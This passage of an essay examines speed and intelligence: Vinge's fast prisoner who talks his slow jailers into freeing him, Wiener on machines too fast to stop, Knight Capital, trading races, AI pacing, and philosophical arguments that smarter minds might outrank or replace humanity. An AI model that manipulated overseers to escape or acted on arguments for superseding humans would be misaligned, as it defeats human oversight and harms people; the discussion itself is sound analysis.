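An agent that works faster completes more tasks, so it can do more good or more harm even if its decisions are no better or worse. Speed can also look like cleverness. Most people have thought of a better reply an hour after an argument, and someone who could do that hour's thinking in a short pause would seem much sharper.

### A million times faster

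Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, takes this idea to an extreme by asking readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a limited data link to the outside, by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One second for the jailers is then 11.6 days for the prisoner. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner, after some years of subjective time, could offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the jailers.

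The prisoner doesn't need to be cleverer than his jailers, because he has about three weeks to prepare his next sentence in the two seconds they spend reading the last one. But he can't learn about them faster than they respond. If he tries ten suggestions on them, one after another, and they take a minute to react to each, he will wait 19 years of his own time for the results.

Vinge calls such a mind "weakly superhuman" and guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind. He thinks strong superhumanity would take more than speed. A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but Vinge doubts that this would produce any human insight. He allows that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

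Arithmetic supports him, at least for problems that can be solved only by trial and error. In a puzzle made of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the number of possible answers, so 20 extra choices multiply it by about a million. If someone has just enough time to check every answer to a puzzle with 30 choices, a million times the speed would let her manage one with 50. A slower solver who spotted a shortcut might manage one with 5,000. In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves. If she checks every possible line, a million times the speed lets her look less than four moves further ahead, counting both players' moves.

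### Bostrom's twenty poodles

In *Genius dogs* (1997), Bostrom asked whether enough extra speed alone would turn a human brain, or a dog's, into a superintelligence. He posed the question to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits.

Bostrom thought a fast enough human might be able to match a superintelligence. A person with enough time can work through any computation by hand, which makes her what theorists call a universal Turing machine. Bostrom assumed that whatever a brain does is a kind of computation, and that the same would be true of a superintelligent mind. If so, some program would do what a superintelligence does, and a fast enough human who followed it would get the same results. He guessed that the program might even be short enough to memorise.

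Bostrom describes a thought experiment in which dogs, with a lot of help, perform feats of genius. A trainer teaches twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, then copies their brains into an enormous computer. The copies run up and down a virtual tape and carry out the simple instructions on it. Because the dogs get bored at different times, the majority's answer counts, and any poodle that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the program simulates the brain of a human genius, the system as a whole can do what the genius can.

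The people who replied, all under the heading *Re: Genius dogs*, were not very impressed. Yudkowsky (1997) answered that the program would be intelligent and the dogs wouldn't, and that it makes no difference whether a dog, a human or a computer carries out the steps. Hal Finney (1997), a programmer, agreed and added that Bostrom had assumed the difficult part, since anyone who already had a superintelligent program could run it on an ordinary computer without the dogs. Anders Sandberg (1997), who later became Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, thought that a faster mind solves more problems in a given time but doesn't find better solutions, so a dog copied into a computer stays a dog even if it lives for thousands of years.

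They were right about the poodles, which would understand no more of the genius's work than a single neuron does. But Finney also asked a better question, about an ordinary man whom a genie speeds up a million times but gives no program, so that he has only his own powers of reasoning. Finney had argued in an earlier debate that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the high-IQ society Mensa, although he admitted that preventing cheating might be difficult.

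Human brains have probably changed little in the last 50,000 years, and in that time people have gone from stone tools to general relativity. This doesn't show that Finney is wrong, because billions of people contributed, including a few like Einstein, and they could correct one another's mistakes. The man in Finney's example would have all that time but only one person's ideas. He would still have better prospects than the dog, because he could invent algebra, or something like it, and then solve problems that had been beyond him. Nobody knows how far one ordinary person could get this way.

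### Slow answers to hard questions

In people, the connection between speed and intelligence depends on how hard the question is. People with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster in simple tasks, according to a review of 172 studies cited in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023). In the paper's own data, 1,176 young adults worked through up to 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty with no time limit. The higher scorers reached correct answers sooner than the others on the first eight puzzles, but took longer on the remaining sixteen.

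The test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers see more of the hard puzzles. This would raise their average time even if they were no slower on any given puzzle. Schirner and colleagues ruled this explanation out by comparing times on each puzzle separately. However, they counted only correct answers, and low scorers who got a very hard puzzle right may have been quick because they guessed.

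Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. When activity in the simulated brain regions was more synchronised, the decision-making circuits processed evidence for longer before reaching a decision and made fewer mistakes. This may be part of the explanation, but in the participants themselves, the correlation between how closely activity in different brain regions was linked and the time taken over correct answers was only 0.13.

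None of this shows that slow thinking makes people clever. Someone may think for longer because she sees more possibilities or because she refuses to guess. If she could go through the same thoughts ten times faster, she would presumably reach the same answer in a tenth of the time. The finding is a reason not to cut thinking short, which a faster mind has less need to do.

### The steps that thought can't hurry

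Most jobs involve something besides thinking. Suppose researchers developing a drug spend nine years thinking and one year waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. If they learn to think 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to about three days, but the year of waiting stays the same. The drug now takes a year and three days instead of ten years, so the project goes 9.9 times faster, not 1,000.

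In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The job used to take 1 unit of time. The slow steps still take 1 − *p*, and the thinking now takes *p*/*s*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
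|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once thinking is 1,000 times faster, speeding it up further hardly helps with any of these jobs. Shortening the slow steps helps much more. If the researchers could halve the year of waiting, the project would go almost 20 times faster than it did originally.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists what those slow steps might be. Amodei runs Anthropic, and he is writing about future AI that would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, since hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there aren't enough planes. His list has five limits:

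- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments need the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Many things can't be done without breaking laws or harming people, and it takes time to change people's habits or the rules for clinical trials.
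- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a clever researcher can sometimes avoid a slow step. Amodei expects researchers to do this more often over time, for instance by replacing experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish. He also thinks some delays in biology that seem to come from slow natural processes happen because nobody has had the right idea. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

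A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is still too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't establish how many of them can be sped up or avoided. CRISPR is also a favourable example, chosen in hindsight, and Amodei's tenfold estimate assumes more and better researchers as well as faster ones. Nobody seems to have measured *p* for biology.

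### Too fast to stop

One way to speed up a project is to stop waiting for people to check it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), warned about this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people can probably eventually understand any machine they build. But they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless.

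Wiener points out that people need information as well as power to prevent an accident. A paralysed patient can't stand up because his muscles don't work. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles, but he falls over because he can't feel what position he is in. Similarly, the operator of a very fast machine may have a working off switch but not know until too late that he should use it.

Wiener concludes that if a machine's actions are irrevocable and too fast for us to interrupt, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." With a slower machine, we could start with a roughly right purpose and correct it as we went.

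What matters is how fast the machine is compared with the people correcting it. One of Wiener's examples is a factory that makes as many bottles as it can. Its owner goes bankrupt because he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Making bottles isn't especially fast, but the news that nobody wanted them was even slower to arrive. Roughly speaking,

$$\text{damage} = \text{damage per hour} \times \text{hours needed to notice, decide and act}$$

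If a process does the same kind of damage 1,000 times faster and people react no faster than before, it will do 1,000 times as much damage before they stop it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Something like this happened to the American stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains the causes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings. Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had put new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003.

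The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the old code used to check whether an order was complete, and hadn't tested whether the old code still worked. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, it kept buying and selling long after it had filled them.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions, an average of about $170,000 for each second of the malfunction. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have placed 270 orders in that time. The SEC concludes that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

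Trying to fix the problem while trading continued also made it worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so incoming orders activated the old code there too.

Knight's loss supports Wiener's point about reaction times, but it also shows that having the right purpose isn't enough. Knight wanted only to fill its customers' orders, as it should have, but its router carried out that purpose incorrectly. Speed wasn't the only problem. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent its staff 97 emails about an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them.

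An automatic check could also have reacted as fast as the router. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but no computer enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed the limit in about a second. People can therefore make a fast process safer by building a fast check for it, but they have to decide in advance what to check. It is easy to specify a dollar limit for an account but much harder to specify what makes a plan fair to people, and a check for the wrong thing would let a bad plan through just as quickly.

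### Deciding sooner or thinking longer

People may also decide badly when they decide too soon, even without a fast machine. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites. After days of secret argument, he chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on 22 October. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different course with far greater risks.

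Robert Kennedy was defending a decision he had helped to make, and nobody can rerun the crisis to check. But historians later learned that the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about. The Soviets might have used them if air strikes had led to an invasion, which makes Kennedy's view more plausible.

This is an argument for deliberating longer, not for thinking slowly. If the advisers could have fit six days of argument into an hour, they could have reached the same conclusion on the first day or considered more options. They would have done worse only if they had used their speed to decide before they finished arguing. But thinking faster would not have sped up everything that helped them. New photographs arrived during the week, and on 21 October an air force general told the president that even a major strike might not destroy all the missiles.

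Slowness was also dangerous in the same crisis. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and deliver, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his agreement to remove the missiles read out on the radio. The two governments set up a direct line the next year.

In some emergencies, any delay can be fatal. By a common estimate, each minute without CPR and defibrillation reduces a person's chance of surviving cardiac arrest by 7 to 10%. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner that had just taken off from New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone on board survived.

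American investigators later had pilots try the same flight in a simulator. Some of those who immediately turned back reached an airport safely. But in one simulation the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and choose what to do, and the plane crashed. A captain who thought 100 times faster would have needed only about a third of a second for this, so he might have thought just as carefully and still reached the runway.

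### Faster than the competition

One person's speed can help everyone in an emergency, but in a contest it may help only that person and leave somebody else worse off. High-frequency trading, in which firms' computers buy and sell shares in tiny fractions of a second, is an unusually clear example of such a contest.

Suppose news in Chicago makes a share worth more. For an instant, traders in New York are still offering it at the old price. Other traders rush to buy it, and those who made the offers rush to cancel them. Everyone may have received the news at the same time, but the exchange handles messages one by one, so whoever gets a message there first wins. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchanges for making it profitable to be first.

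Trading firms spend a great deal to act on price differences before their rivals do. The NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes firms paying for early access to price data and putting their computers in the exchange's data centre. In 2010 a company finished a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time for data from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

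Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of 100, so each gets 50. Faster equipment costs 30, and a firm that is faster than its rival wins the whole prize. If only one firm buys the equipment, it makes 70 and its rival makes nothing. If both buy it, they are equally fast again and make 20 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both firms buy the equipment and end up worse off than if neither had. According to *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the research by Budish and colleagues, competition between real high-frequency traders has not eliminated the prize either.

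Researchers couldn't easily study these races at first because ordinary trading records show only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used stock exchange messages that also record failed attempts to trade or cancel. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found about one race per minute for each share. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they accounted for about 20% of trading in those shares.

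The average race is worth very little, but there are a great many races. In the working paper, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They estimate that races in the world's stock markets have about $5 billion a year at stake. This figure is rough because it extends results from one exchange to markets that may work differently.

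Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and liquid, as Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. A market is liquid if people can easily buy or sell without moving the price much. Fast traders supply liquidity by offering to buy and sell throughout the day. Because they can update their prices quickly when news arrives, they take less risk and can offer other investors better terms.

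This defence is a convincing argument for replacing floor traders with computers, but a less convincing one for saving the last few millionths of a second, which matter mainly because a rival might be slower. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. So fast trading may have made markets cheaper overall, even though the race for further speed now makes them more expensive.

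Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction, so that traders compete on price. A firm that is 5 millionths of a second faster than its rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second of an interval, which would happen about one time in 20,000. Budish co-wrote both papers and has an interest in his proposal's success, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who makes it. If every firm became ten times faster, the same firms would win most of the races, and investors would hardly notice.

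### The pace of AI development

How fast a mind thinks is different from how fast people build more capable minds. A company could spend fifty years developing a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human, or release a slightly smarter machine every month without making any of them think faster.

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, not to make models that take longer to answer. He worries that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The two kinds of speed are connected because a model that thinks faster may also speed up AI research, though the slow steps in that research limit how much.

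Amodei's reason for slowing down is much like Wiener's, since both think people need enough time to notice and correct mistakes. Amodei adds that the extra time helps only if people can use it. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

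Waiting can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 2026, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development and argues for legal "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He runs one of the companies that such limits would affect, so he has a commercial interest in how governments design them.

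Governments may take years to pass such laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Wiener had a similar worry about science in general. He thought individual scientists see only a small part of a process that takes generations, and that even if knowledge is always better than ignorance, we shouldn't necessarily use new powers as soon as we have them.

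## Are intelligence and speed good in themselves?

So far, intelligence and speed have been judged by their effects. Many people also think that intelligence is valuable for its own sake. They may mean that using one's intellect is part of a good life, that a more intelligent being matters more than a less intelligent one, or that a world with more intelligence is a better world. Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the others. For example, a retired teacher may think that learning Greek makes her life better without thinking that it gives her a stronger claim than her neighbour to a hospital bed.

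### Intellect as part of a good life

In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks contemplation above every other activity. He says that it uses the best part of us, that we can keep it up longer than any physical activity, that it needs little equipment or company, and that we do it only for its own sake. In chapter 8 he argues that the gods are supremely happy and that, since it would be absurd to imagine them signing contracts and returning deposits, their activity must be contemplation.

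Aristotle's argument about the gods convinces few people now. He also argues that contemplation needs little equipment and has no further aim, but the same is true of lying in the sun. His case therefore depends mostly on his claim that the intellect is the best part of us, which anyone who doubts his conclusion will also doubt.

John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. He thinks they nearly always prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, even when these bring more discontent. He concludes that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool may disagree, but Mill replies that he knows only his own side of the question.

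Socrates may not know the fool's side either. He knows what drinking and gossiping are like for him, but he may find them much duller than someone who is fully absorbed in them. Mill also admits that many people who can enjoy the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones, and explains that they have lost the capacity for the higher ones. This may be true of some of them, but it makes the test hard to fail. Mill also thinks only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends. If his test works, it shows that Socrates has better pleasures, not that his intelligence would be worth anything without them.

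In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross lists four things that are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. To test whether knowledge belongs on the list, he asks readers to compare two worlds that are equal in the other three goods, but in one of them people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. If knowledge were good only because it is useful or pleasant, the two worlds would be equally good, but Ross thinks nobody can doubt that the one with more understanding is better.

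Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), tries to explain why knowledge belongs on such a list. He thinks that a good life develops the capacities essential to human beings, including the capacities to form justified beliefs and carry out complex plans. He ranks pieces of knowledge by how much they explain. Knowing a law of physics is worth more than knowing the exact number of grains of sand on a beach, because the law explains many facts and the number explains almost nothing else. The theory needs an account of human nature that includes reasoning but excludes bad traits, such as the tendency to hold grudges, and philosophers disagree about whether Hurka has one.

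Aristotle, Ross and Hurka all value what people do or achieve with their intelligence. Aristotle says in Book I that the prizes at Olympia go to those who compete, not to the strongest people present. Suppose two sisters come to understand relativity equally well, one in a week and the other in a year. The quicker sister has more ability, but ability isn't one of the goods on Ross's list. Her speed gives her an advantage only if she uses the other 51 weeks to learn something else.

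### The brilliant torturer

Suppose two worlds have the same torturer, the same victims and the same amount of pain. In one world he follows a manual, and in the other he is a brilliant neurologist who understands exactly why each procedure hurts. Ross's method seems to imply that the neurologist's world is better because it contains more knowledge. Many people would say it is no better, and some would say it is worse.

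A follower of Kant can say that understanding is good only when it belongs to someone with a good will. Ross could reply instead that the neurologist presumably takes an interest in his victims' pain that the man with the manual doesn't, and that this makes the neurologist more vicious. The two worlds then aren't equal in virtue, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of knowledge.

Suppose instead that the torturer spends his evenings studying galaxies, and this has no effect on his work. It is then much easier to believe that his understanding of galaxies is one good thing in a terrible life. Hurka's theory allows for this because it doesn't include moral virtue among the things that make a life good. Under the theory, the torturer is wrong to ruin other people's lives, but his own life is still better for the astronomy. So knowledge may keep its value even in a terrible life, but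 that value is small compared with the harm, and nobody would accept more torture in exchange for better astronomy.

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad, explain Ross's result differently. They say that people learn to approve of knowledge because it is nearly always useful or enjoyable eventually. People still approve of it when a philosopher tells them to assume that it brings no extra pleasure, just as someone may flinch from a spider he knows is plastic. Henry Sidgwick argued along these lines in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he observed that people praise knowledge and other supposed goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure these goods produce.

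A hedonist can also compare two universes, one containing only rocks and the other containing the same rocks and a machine that proves theorems but feels nothing. It is hard to see why the machine makes the second universe better. Ross could answer that a machine without consciousness doesn't really know anything, but then intelligence without consciousness has no intrinsic value on his view either.

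Hedonists have difficulties too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life, apparently because they want to do real things and know what is really happening. Hedonists can again attribute this reluctance to ordinary habits, such as a sensible distrust of machines that might break down, but this explanation is less convincing because they rely on it so often.

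### Would a cleverer being count for more?

A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right. Most people think a rock doesn't count at all, and a sheep counts for something but less than a person. If this difference between sheep and people comes from their mental abilities, a being whose abilities exceeded ours as much as ours exceed a sheep's might count for more than we do.

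In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that greater intelligence gives someone higher moral status. On the account he favours, a person is any being who can respond to reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable, however well they do these things. An accountant who reasons far better than his brother doesn't have a stronger right to life. Buchanan thinks this holds however much someone's abilities improve, so a vastly improved person would still be a person.

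In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replies that there may be more than one threshold. He compares moral status to a Spanish school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ quite a lot in how well they speak Spanish and still belong in the same class, but a large enough improvement would move either of them up. Similarly, all human adults could have equal moral status even if a much more capable being, a "post-person", had a higher one.

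It isn't obvious what a higher status could add if nobody may sacrifice a person anyway. Agar borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that people's protection against being sacrificed is strong but not absolute. For example, it might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to save a whole town. Saving enough people to justify sacrificing one person might still not justify sacrificing a post-person.

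Buchanan's harder question is what a being would have to be able to do to qualify as a post-person. Agar answers that we shouldn't expect to know, because if we properly understood the kind of reasoning that makes someone a post-person, we could do it ourselves, at least badly, and would already be post-persons. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. He argues that such beings would probably recognise a status higher than ours, since we already know of three levels (rocks, sheep and persons) and it would be surprising if the endless range of possible minds above ours contained no fourth.

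Agar admits that three cases make a small sample. A pattern seen in so few cases may or may not continue. Someone who had watched ice melt and water boil might expect another change at higher temperatures, and would be right, since a hot enough gas turns into plasma, but someone who had watched a child learn to crawl, walk and run might expect a fourth stage and would be wrong. The comparison with mathematics is also too generous. Mathematicians gain nothing if we believe them about 0.999…, but beings who concluded that they counted for more than everyone else would gain a great deal if we believed them. Even sincere people are bad at judging such questions when they benefit from the answer.

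A being can improve greatly without gaining a higher moral status. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone who can run at 100 miles an hour, and finds no reason to think she would count for more than other people. Thinking faster seems similar. If a woman starts reaching the same decisions for the same reasons in a thousandth of the time, it is hard to see why her life should matter more than before.

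Ability alone isn't enough on Buchanan's account either. A paperclip maker could be better than any human at finding means to its end and still be unable to give or accept moral reasons. Buchanan's account would then place it below the threshold that ordinary people meet.

We can also give some beings priority without ranking their value. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan imagines four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. He thinks the dog should go overboard, although it has the same inherent value as the people, because it would lose less by dying. By the same reasoning, a mind with a much richer life ahead of it might deserve the last place in the boat over a human, even though their interests count equally.

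### Should we want to share a world with our betters?

Agar thinks post-persons are possible, but that it would be wrong to risk creating them. He assumes that they would treat ordinary people exactly as we deserve, but he fears what we would deserve once they existed. People use monkeys in painful and lethal experiments to find treatments for human diseases, and many people think this is justified. If post-persons stood to us as we stand to monkeys, they might be justified in experimenting on us. Agar doubts that we would get much in return, since a doctor today would have to justify putting a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for Parkinson's treatment. He adds that we have no obligation to create beings whose needs might justify such experiments.

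How much we would lose if post-persons existed depends on how much higher their moral status would be than ours. Agar expects a large gap because the gaps between rocks, sheep and persons are large. But *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends the view that crossing a threshold makes a moderate rather than a radical difference to a being's status. If that is right, post-persons might be entitled to be saved before us when not everyone can be saved, but not to experiment on us.

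In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) argues that the comparison with monkeys is flawed. Monkeys are worse off because people exist, but people often treat monkeys wrongly. Agar's post-persons never treat anyone wrongly, so the right comparison is with a world where people give animals everything that morality requires. If morality requires generous compensation for the harms we impose, animals in that world might not be worse off because of us, and we might not be worse off because of post-persons.

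Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left us worse off. He imagines an observer who can add people to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them will make the animals suffer, but many of the people will have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer should refuse, and post-persons might have richer lives than ours. This is a reasonable point, but their intelligence now matters because of the lives it lets them lead.

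### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

The argument becomes more uncomfortable if the richer lives replace ours. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that once we can design artificial beings with much better lives than ours, humanity should die out and leave them our resources. Shiller proposes that people have fewer and fewer biological children over several generations, without anyone being killed or forced. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

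His argument goes as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. We will be able to leave out many of our defects, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and the decay of old age.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
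4. The Earth's resources are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans can.
5. So we should replace ourselves with such beings.

Shiller supports the third step with the example of global warming. Heavy pollution will change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the ruined climate would never have existed without the pollution. Most of us still think it is wrong to pollute for our own gain. We must therefore care about how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good reason to care about making their lives worse but not about making them better.

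One could object that we owe future people a decent life, not the best possible one. On this view, a family in a flooded city would have a complaint against us, but a reasonably happy human in the year 2300 would not have one merely because a happier machine could have lived in her place. This fits how most people think about having children, since few feel obliged to forgo a child so that someone else can have a happier one.

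Shiller's argument depends little on intelligence. It would work just as well if the artificial beings were no cleverer than we are but were much happier and needed less food and space, and it would fail if they were a thousand times cleverer but just as miserable as people often are. Shiller also wants them to be kind and wise, but he assumes that their designers will make them kind rather than expecting kindness to come with intelligence.

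The argument also depends heavily on consciousness, which Shiller assumes without trying to prove. Suppose that a world of artificial beings would contain *m* times as much well-being as a human one if they are conscious and none if they aren't. If *c* is the chance that they are conscious, replacement increases expected well-being only if

$$c > \frac{1}{m}$$

If the artificial world would be three times as good, *c* has to be above one in three. But a gamble with those odds would have a large chance of leaving a planet full of machines and nobody conscious. Even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument, it would usually be better to wait until more is known about consciousness, because a few centuries' delay would do little harm compared with a permanent mistake.

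Shiller answers several other objections. If imperfection makes lives better, designers could include the right amount of it, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had it. If humans add to the world's diversity, a few small communities of us would be enough. He concedes that some readers will take his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, which seems a fair response if they can say which one.

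### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who interviews researchers about the long-term future of AI, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a mind so capable and so morally valuable that we ought to prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. Moral value matters far more than capability in this definition, because a mind that was merely capable might only be very good at making paperclips, and that would give nobody a reason to step aside for it.

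In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson says he and Faggella disagreed about what a far smarter mind would value. Faggella expected its morality to be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to a sea snail, and thought we should make our peace with that. Aaronson replied that all thriving civilisations might agree on the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like to be treated, just as they would agree that 5 is prime. If they don't, and our descendants' morality is utterly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future and would rather enjoy life while he can.

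Faggella answered in the comments that the Golden Rule is mostly a mammalian idea, though he said he hoped Aaronson was right. Aaronson wrote that he had never expressed confidence in moral realism and only wanted to keep the possibility open.

Even a universal Golden Rule might not protect us. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would agree to be melted down if that led to more paperclips. It could do the same to us and claim to be treating us as it would like to be treated. The rule works well among people partly because most of them want similar things.

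But Aaronson raises a real difficulty for Faggella. We can call a successor worthy only if it meets some standard. If its values are completely beyond us, we can't tell whether it meets any standard we care about, and "worthy" comes to mean little more than "very clever". Agar might suggest that we defer to it as we defer to mathematicians, but we trust mathematicians because we can check some of their work and because bridges built with their results stay up. A mind whose values made no sense to us would have no such record. The comparison with sea snails also gives us no reason to welcome such a mind, since it gives a snail no reason to be glad that humans came along.

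### Forty-two days in an hour

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human one experiences about 42 days in one hour of outside time. Whether that hour contains 42 days' worth of happiness or only an hour's worth depends on how the value of an experience relates to time.

Many people think that subjective time is what counts. Suppose that a mind's average welfare is *w* per subjective hour, that it runs *s* times as fast as a human mind, and that it runs for *T* outside hours. Its total welfare is then

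$$W = s \times w \times T$$

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give speed as one of several reasons why digital minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If they are right, speed would greatly strengthen an argument like Shiller's, because one computer could fit many happy lifetimes into the time a human takes to live one.

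However, *w* can be negative, and then speed multiplies the suffering. A lonely mind running at 1,000 times human speed spends about a week alone while its operator takes a ten-minute coffee break. Even a mind that is happy most of the time can be worse off overall for running faster. Suppose it spends 90% of its time at a welfare of +1 and 10% in agony at −10. Its average welfare is −0.1, so an outside hour adds up to −0.1 at human speed and −100 at 1,000 times that speed.

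In *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that we shouldn't be confident that subjective time is what counts. He accepts that a pain can feel longer than it is, and asks what this feeling consists in. It can't just be a false belief, because mistakenly thinking that a five-minute pain lasted six minutes doesn't make the pain worse.

In his summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen considers two theories of what makes an event feel longer. According to the first, an event feels longer when we have more conscious thoughts during it. Mogensen replies that what someone thinks while she has toothache may matter, but the rate at which she thinks doesn't seem to make the toothache worse. According to the second, experience is divided into separate frames, like a film, and an event feels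 longer when it takes up more frames. That could make a pain worse if each frame is a short burst of pain and the bursts are packed more closely together. But the pain would then be worse because it fills more objective time, which doesn't support the view that subjective time matters in itself.

The dispute affects animals as well as imaginary minds. Some animals see flickering in a light that looks steady to others, which may mean that time passes more slowly for them. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can detect about 146 flashes a second, and the leatherback turtle about 15. If flicker rates measured subjective time and subjective time determined welfare, an hour of pain would be nearly ten times as bad for the bird as for the turtle. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* puts the chance that time passes at different rates for different animals, and that the difference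 matters morally, at about 70%. Mogensen puts it between 10% and 30%, though he says his estimate isn't very stable.

### Turning up the computer's clock

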